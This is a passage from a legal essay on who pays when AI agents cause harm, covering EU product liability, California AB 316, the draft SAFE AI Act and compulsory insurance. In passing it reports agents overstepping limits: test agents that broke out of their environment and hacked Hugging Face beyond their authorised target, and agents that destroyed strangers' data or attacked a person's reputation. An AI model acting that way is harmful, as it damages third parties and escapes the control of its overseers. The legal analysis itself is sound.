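2. The company, the owner or both pay into a compensation fund or buy insurance, either once or at regular intervals.
3. A victim looks up the number and finds the fund, its limits and the names of its contributors.
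4. The victim claims against the robot, and the fund or insurer pays.
5. The contributors owe nothing more, because paying in has limited their liability.

If the scheme covered software and adopted the strict liability that Parliament was considering, Paul could recover his €1,500 by proving only his loss and that the agent had caused it. He would not need to find out whether Anna or the company had been careless. Anna's agent would not have qualified in 2017, because Parliament's definition of a smart robot required at least a minor physical body. But the register would be just as useful for software. Scott Shambaugh could have used one to find someone to claim against while the operator of MJ Rathbun was still anonymous.

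The fifth step is the troubling one. Suppose the fund is limited to €500,000 and a faulty release of the agent destroys data worth €5 million. The victims receive a tenth of their losses, and the company keeps its profits. The company also has less reason to add an approval prompt for deletions, because its losses are capped.

More than 150 experts in law, robotics and other fields objected to electronic personhood in an open letter to the Commission in 2018. They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do and owed too much to science fiction. Nathalie Nevejans, the French legal scholar who led the letter, warned that electronic personhood would erase manufacturers' responsibility. She had already opposed the idea in *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study she wrote for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee before the vote.

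Defenders of electronic personhood pointed to companies, which are legal persons although they have no minds. A company can own property, make contracts and pay damages, and its shareholders usually lose no more than they invested. Defenders argued that legal personhood could be an equally practical device for robots, since it does not imply that its holder is human.

The comparison answers the complaint that only humans can be persons in law, but it does little to solve the problem of the shield. A company acts through people. Its directors have legal duties, and courts can sometimes hold them personally liable or ban them from running another company. An electronic person would have no directors unless the law required some, and the threat of losing a career could not deter it. It would also have only the money its contributors gave it, and they would have an incentive to give little. A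 legislature could set a high minimum, but then the insurance would protect Paul, and the agent's personhood would add almost nothing.

Parliament dropped the idea of electronic personhood in October 2020. In a resolution on civil liability for AI, it said that any reform should begin by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality. It proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems, and fault-based liability for other operators. It defined an operator as someone who had some control over the risk and benefited from the system. This linked liability to control much more directly than personhood did, but the Commission did not turn it into law either.

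### Duties without personhood

A legislature could also give an agent legal duties without giving it rights, property or a fund. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for their owners as readily as they would do any other task. Developers would also have to design agents to refuse illegal actions, at least where the stakes are high.

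The law firm Jones Walker describes a distinction, drawn by Gervais and Nay, that helps explain how something could have legal duties without being a legal person. Status concerns whether something is a legal person, while attribution concerns how the law assigns intent and responsibility, and it "can operate without status". A court could therefore find that an agent had done something unlawful and hold its developer, deployer or user responsible.

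This approach suits some of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. One had written that its user authorised access only to the target server. If it had been trained to put legal limits above passing the test, it might have stopped there.

Anna's agent made a different mistake. It did not know that the photographs were Paul's, so an instruction never to destroy other people's property would not have stopped it. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 softbot had the same weakness, because it could protect only what it could identify. Anna's agent would have needed a duty to find out who owned the files before permanently deleting them. A careful person would do that, but training an agent to be careful is harder than training it to refuse a plainly illegal request.

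The agent's duty would not get Paul his €1,500 either, because an agent without money cannot pay damages. O'Keefe and colleagues offer a way to prevent harm, but legislators would still need another rule on who pays compensation when an agent breaks its duty.

### Software as a defective product

The EU puts most of the burden on manufacturers. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the manufacturer of a defective product must compensate people the product injures, however careful the manufacturer was. The directive replaces a 1985 law and expressly counts software as a product. It applies whether the software runs on the customer's computer or on the company's servers, a distinction that mattered a great deal in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity.

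The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December.) The old law still governs earlier products. However, according to the directive's preamble, a software update or continued learning can change a product so substantially that it counts as newly marketed. An agent that Anna bought in October may therefore come under the new rules later.

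In Paul's case, the manufacturer is the company that sold Anna the agent. The laboratory that trained the model may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, Paul can claim the whole sum from either, and they can settle their shares between themselves. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, he can claim against its importer or authorised representative. Anna owes him nothing under the directive because she is not in the business of making or supplying the agent.

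A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One mistake may not be enough to prove a defect. Herbosch (2025) observes in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI decisions, like human ones, are inherently imperfect. Paul would do better to challenge the agent's design. He could argue that people are entitled to expect an agent either to ask before permanently deleting a shared album or to move it to a bin for a month.

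The company might reply that the agent had learned from Anna, who had spent two years throwing away old pictures. Heckman and Wobbrock thought in 1999 that this kind of adaptation might excuse a developer. But the directive requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, and according to its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm.

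This is close to a direct reply to Matthias, who thought it unjust to hold makers responsible for what a machine learned after they released it. Although the company did not choose what the agent learned, it chose to sell an agent that learns and to let it delete files based on what it had learned.

Many software companies keep some control over their products after selling them. Under the old law, courts judged whether a product was defective as of the time it first went on sale. Under the new law, a manufacturer that still controls a product through updates, as the maker of Anna's agent might, can also be liable for defects that appear later, including those caused by a bad update or the lack of a necessary security update.

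### What Paul would have to prove

Paul must prove that the agent was defective, that he suffered a loss and that the defect caused the loss. He has never used the agent and cannot see how it works, so he would find this very difficult to prove without help.

The first kind of help is disclosure. If Paul presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, such as a storage record showing that Anna's agent emptied the album, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence it holds. This could include an interaction log, which might show that the agent detected Paul's name on the album and emptied it anyway. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in a form Paul can understand. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

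The second kind of help is a set of presumptions, which the company can try to rebut. A court must presume that the agent was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- Paul shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

The third may not apply here. If Anna had asked for a weather forecast and the agent had deleted the album, the malfunction would be obvious. But deleting photographs is one way to free up space, so the company could say the agent misunderstood a vague request rather than malfunctioned.

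A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If Paul still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure in proving the defect, that it caused his loss, or both, he need only show that what he cannot prove is likely. This matters for an agent whose model may not make the same choice twice. Without the presumption, a company could defeat a claim by pointing out that nobody can explain exactly why the model chose that folder.

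Disclosure, however, covers only evidence that the defendant has, and an agent that runs on Anna's own computer may leave its records there. A company might prefer to keep no useful log, but this would be risky because the judge could still infer from what happened that a defect was likely.

One of the company's defences is that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control, although member states may restrict this defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company's own engineers knew. The defence would be hard to use for Paul's photographs because so many reports of agents destroying files have been published. It might have worked for the first agent that attacked a stranger's reputation, but the directive does not cover that kind of harm.

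The company could also blame Anna for her vague instruction. That would not reduce what it owes Paul, because a manufacturer remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's conduct together cause the damage. Paul's own carelessness can reduce the award, however, so the company might argue that he should have kept a backup.

The directive therefore gives the company a strong reason to add a recycle bin, a backup or an approval prompt that names the album's owner, but gives Anna no reason to write clearer instructions. Putting the incentive on the company seems right, since it can redesign the agent for every customer at once, but this does little to improve the habits of users who give agents far more access than they need.

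### Losses outside the directive

Paul's album is the kind of loss the directive covers, because it includes the destruction of data unless anyone uses that data professionally. If he were a wedding photographer and the album held his clients' pictures, he could not claim for them. The rule for physical property is more generous and excludes only things used *exclusively* for work. A camera he used for both weddings and holidays would qualify, but a folder he used for both might not.

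He can recover the €1,500 because it is the cost of restoring his data. If he could have downloaded the photographs again for free, he might have had no financial loss. The missing pictures were the most valuable thing he lost, but he may get no compensation for them because they had no market price and each country decides whether to award money for distress.

Most of the losses in earlier cases would also fall outside the directive. The traveller's bad ticket to Lisbon and Heyneman's Davos sponsorship caused purely financial losses. Shambaugh could not claim for damage to his reputation, though a person can claim for medically recognised psychological harm. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company, and the directive entitles only human beings to compensation. In any case, OpenAI had never put its test agents on the market. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment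 and the release of open-source models among the limits on the scope of product liability in general.

The directive also does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If Anna had installed such an agent herself, Paul might have no manufacturer to sue except the firm that sold her access to the model, and he would have to show that the model was defective. A company that built the same free software into a paid product would be liable for it.

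Member states must also pass laws by 9 December 2026 to put the directive into effect, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If Paul's country is late, he generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but the country's courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could.

Europeans with claims against Anna, or against a business that deploys an agent it did not make, mostly have to use national rules on fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

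In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament. Recent incidents have revived calls for a new law, partly because agents can now cause harm during testing, before they go on sale.

### The defence that California barred

California's AB 316, now Civil Code section 1714.46, applies when someone sues a person or company that "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

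If Paul and Anna lived in California, Paul could sue both Anna and the company for negligence, and AB 316 would bar them both from arguing in their defence that the agent acted by itself. The law applies to Anna as well as to technology companies because she used the agent.

The section does not make either of them liable. Paul still has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused his loss. *AB 316*, the California Legislature's analysis of the bill for the state senate, quotes the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill". It also notes that late amendments on 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain.

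A defendant can still contest causation. The company might show that the storage service had lost the album before the agent reached it. A defendant can also present evidence about foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. Anna could say that she had no reason to expect a tidying program to touch somebody else's album. She could blame the company for leaving out an approval prompt, and the company could blame her for connecting the agent to a shared folder. A jury would then divide responsibility between them, as the jury in the Tesla case did, but it presumably could not assign a share to the agent.

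The barred defence, "the agent acted autonomously", differs little from permitted ones such as "nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do this", and a good lawyer can usually turn the first into the second. The change still matters, because the second is a claim about what people knew or should have known. Paul can answer that claim with test results, complaints from other customers and reports of similar accidents, none of which would help him against a bare assertion that the machine had a will of its own.

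Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It may be narrower in practice than its supporters hoped, because it mostly confirms how courts were likely to decide. Heckman and Wobbrock reported in the 1990s that courts did not accept "but my agent did it", and the Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's version of that defence without a special law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, a federation of labour unions supported the bill, while the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

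AB 316 encourages everyone who could have prevented the accident to take the ordinary precautions of negligence law. Anna has some reason to limit the agent's access, and the company has some reason to require approval for deletions. But Paul has to show which of them was careless. If both took reasonable care, he pays for the recovery himself.

### Liability for what nobody intended

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act) would remove that last difficulty for some victims. Its sponsors in the US House of Representatives, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. A discussion draft invites comments before the sponsors introduce a bill, so the proposal is at a very early stage.

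The draft mainly aims to prevent dangerous releases. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block models that seem unacceptably dangerous. It would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

If the final wording is as broad as that description, Paul would need to prove that the model took the action and that the action harmed him, but not that anybody had been careless. This resembles strict liability, and it covers the kind of case that worried Matthias. It would also suit Hugging Face much better than the EU directive does. Jacobs seems to have had that attack in mind, since she complains in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara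 Jacobs, 2026) of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

Much would depend on whose intention counts. Nobody intended to destroy Paul's photographs, so his case is simple. If Anna had, out of spite, told the agent to delete them, the laboratory could argue that the action was intended, though by her rather than by the laboratory. It would make sense for Anna to pay, because otherwise a user could do deliberate damage at the developer's expense.

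The draft's choice of who pays is also debatable. It concerns developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones), so the laboratory would probably be the defendant if its model were among them. But the company that sold the agent decided to let it delete files without approval, and the laboratory may have known little about the product.

A laboratory that had to pay for such accidents would train its models to check who owns a file. It could also refuse to supply companies whose products delete files without asking, or make them reimburse it for any damages. This might work well because a few laboratories supply most agents and could improve them all through their contracts. But it would give those laboratories even more power over the companies that depend on them, and a small company might have to pay for a model's mistake because it had no choice but to accept the contract.

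A model bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. It would also let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers liable together, with shares based on what each contributed to the harm. Courts deciding whether a model was defective would consider its security, testing and mechanisms for human control, so a missing stop button would be evidence for the victim.

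The SAFE AI Act would leave stronger state laws in place, so AB 316 would probably survive. Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is delay, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports on a competing proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which is meant to help third parties sue companies that develop AI.

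### Whether to require insurance

A right to damages is worth little if the person who owes them cannot pay. Anna might be able to pay €1,500, but few people could pay for a destroyed business database, and one bad release could bankrupt a small developer. This is why many countries require drivers to insure their cars, and why British law makes the insurer of a self-driving car pay the victim first. Parliament's 2017 resolution suggested similar compulsory insurance for certain kinds of robots.

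For ordinary accidents, the cost could be small. Suppose a company has a million subscribers and its agent destroys the data of 200 strangers a year, at an average cost of €1,500. The total is €300,000, or 30 cents per subscriber, before the insurer's expenses and profit. If the company adds a 30-day bin that saves nine albums out of ten, the figure falls to 3 cents. An insurer that charges less for agents with a bin would reward the company for letting users undo deletions.

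Agents may not fail so evenly, however. If a faulty update made the same agent destroy the data of 100,000 people in one night, the bill would be €150 million, equal to 500 years of those 30-cent contributions. Car crashes are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict roughly how many it will pay for. But most agents depend on models from a few laboratories, so one fault could affect the customers of many companies at once. Insurers would probably cap their cover, leaving the victims of the largest accidents the least protected.

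Insurers also have trouble pricing policies. In *The new liability surface of AI agents*, Li, an actuary, discusses the agent that deleted a safety researcher's inbox. The records were thin and the agent's behaviour was unpredictable, so it was hard to establish exactly what it had done and why. An insurer can refuse to cover an agent that does not keep a proper log. If insurance were compulsory, that condition would work almost like a regulation written by insurers.

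*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) raises a different objection: even if strict liability makes AI safer, it could hurt the people it is meant to protect by greatly increasing what they pay to insure against injury. A company that has to cover every accident will raise its prices, and customers may pay more for protection through the product than they would for their own policy.

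This worry is most serious when the victims are also the customers. Paul does not subscribe to Anna's agent, so he pays nothing extra if its price rises, and it is fair for subscribers to pay for the damage their agents do to strangers. It would be harder to justify charging Anna €5 a month to insure her against bad airline tickets, because she might prefer to take that risk.

A duty to insure every agent would therefore be excessive. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends compulsory cover for only some AI and strict liability for only some of the harm it does, while Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for more research on combining different approaches. A sensible test, which also suits keeper liability, would be what an agent can do to outsiders without approval. A company would have to insure an agent that can delete shared files, publish articles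 or move money on its own, but not one that only suggests flights. The company could then avoid the premium by giving users more control.

The duty to insure should fall on companies that sell agents, because they decide when an agent must ask for approval and can spread the cost over all their customers. This would still not cover someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who assembled an agent from free software and ran it anonymously. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution proposed a fund for damage that no insurance covered, which could compensate that person's victims. Insured companies and their customers would probably have to pay for it, including customers who had kept every approval prompt switched on.
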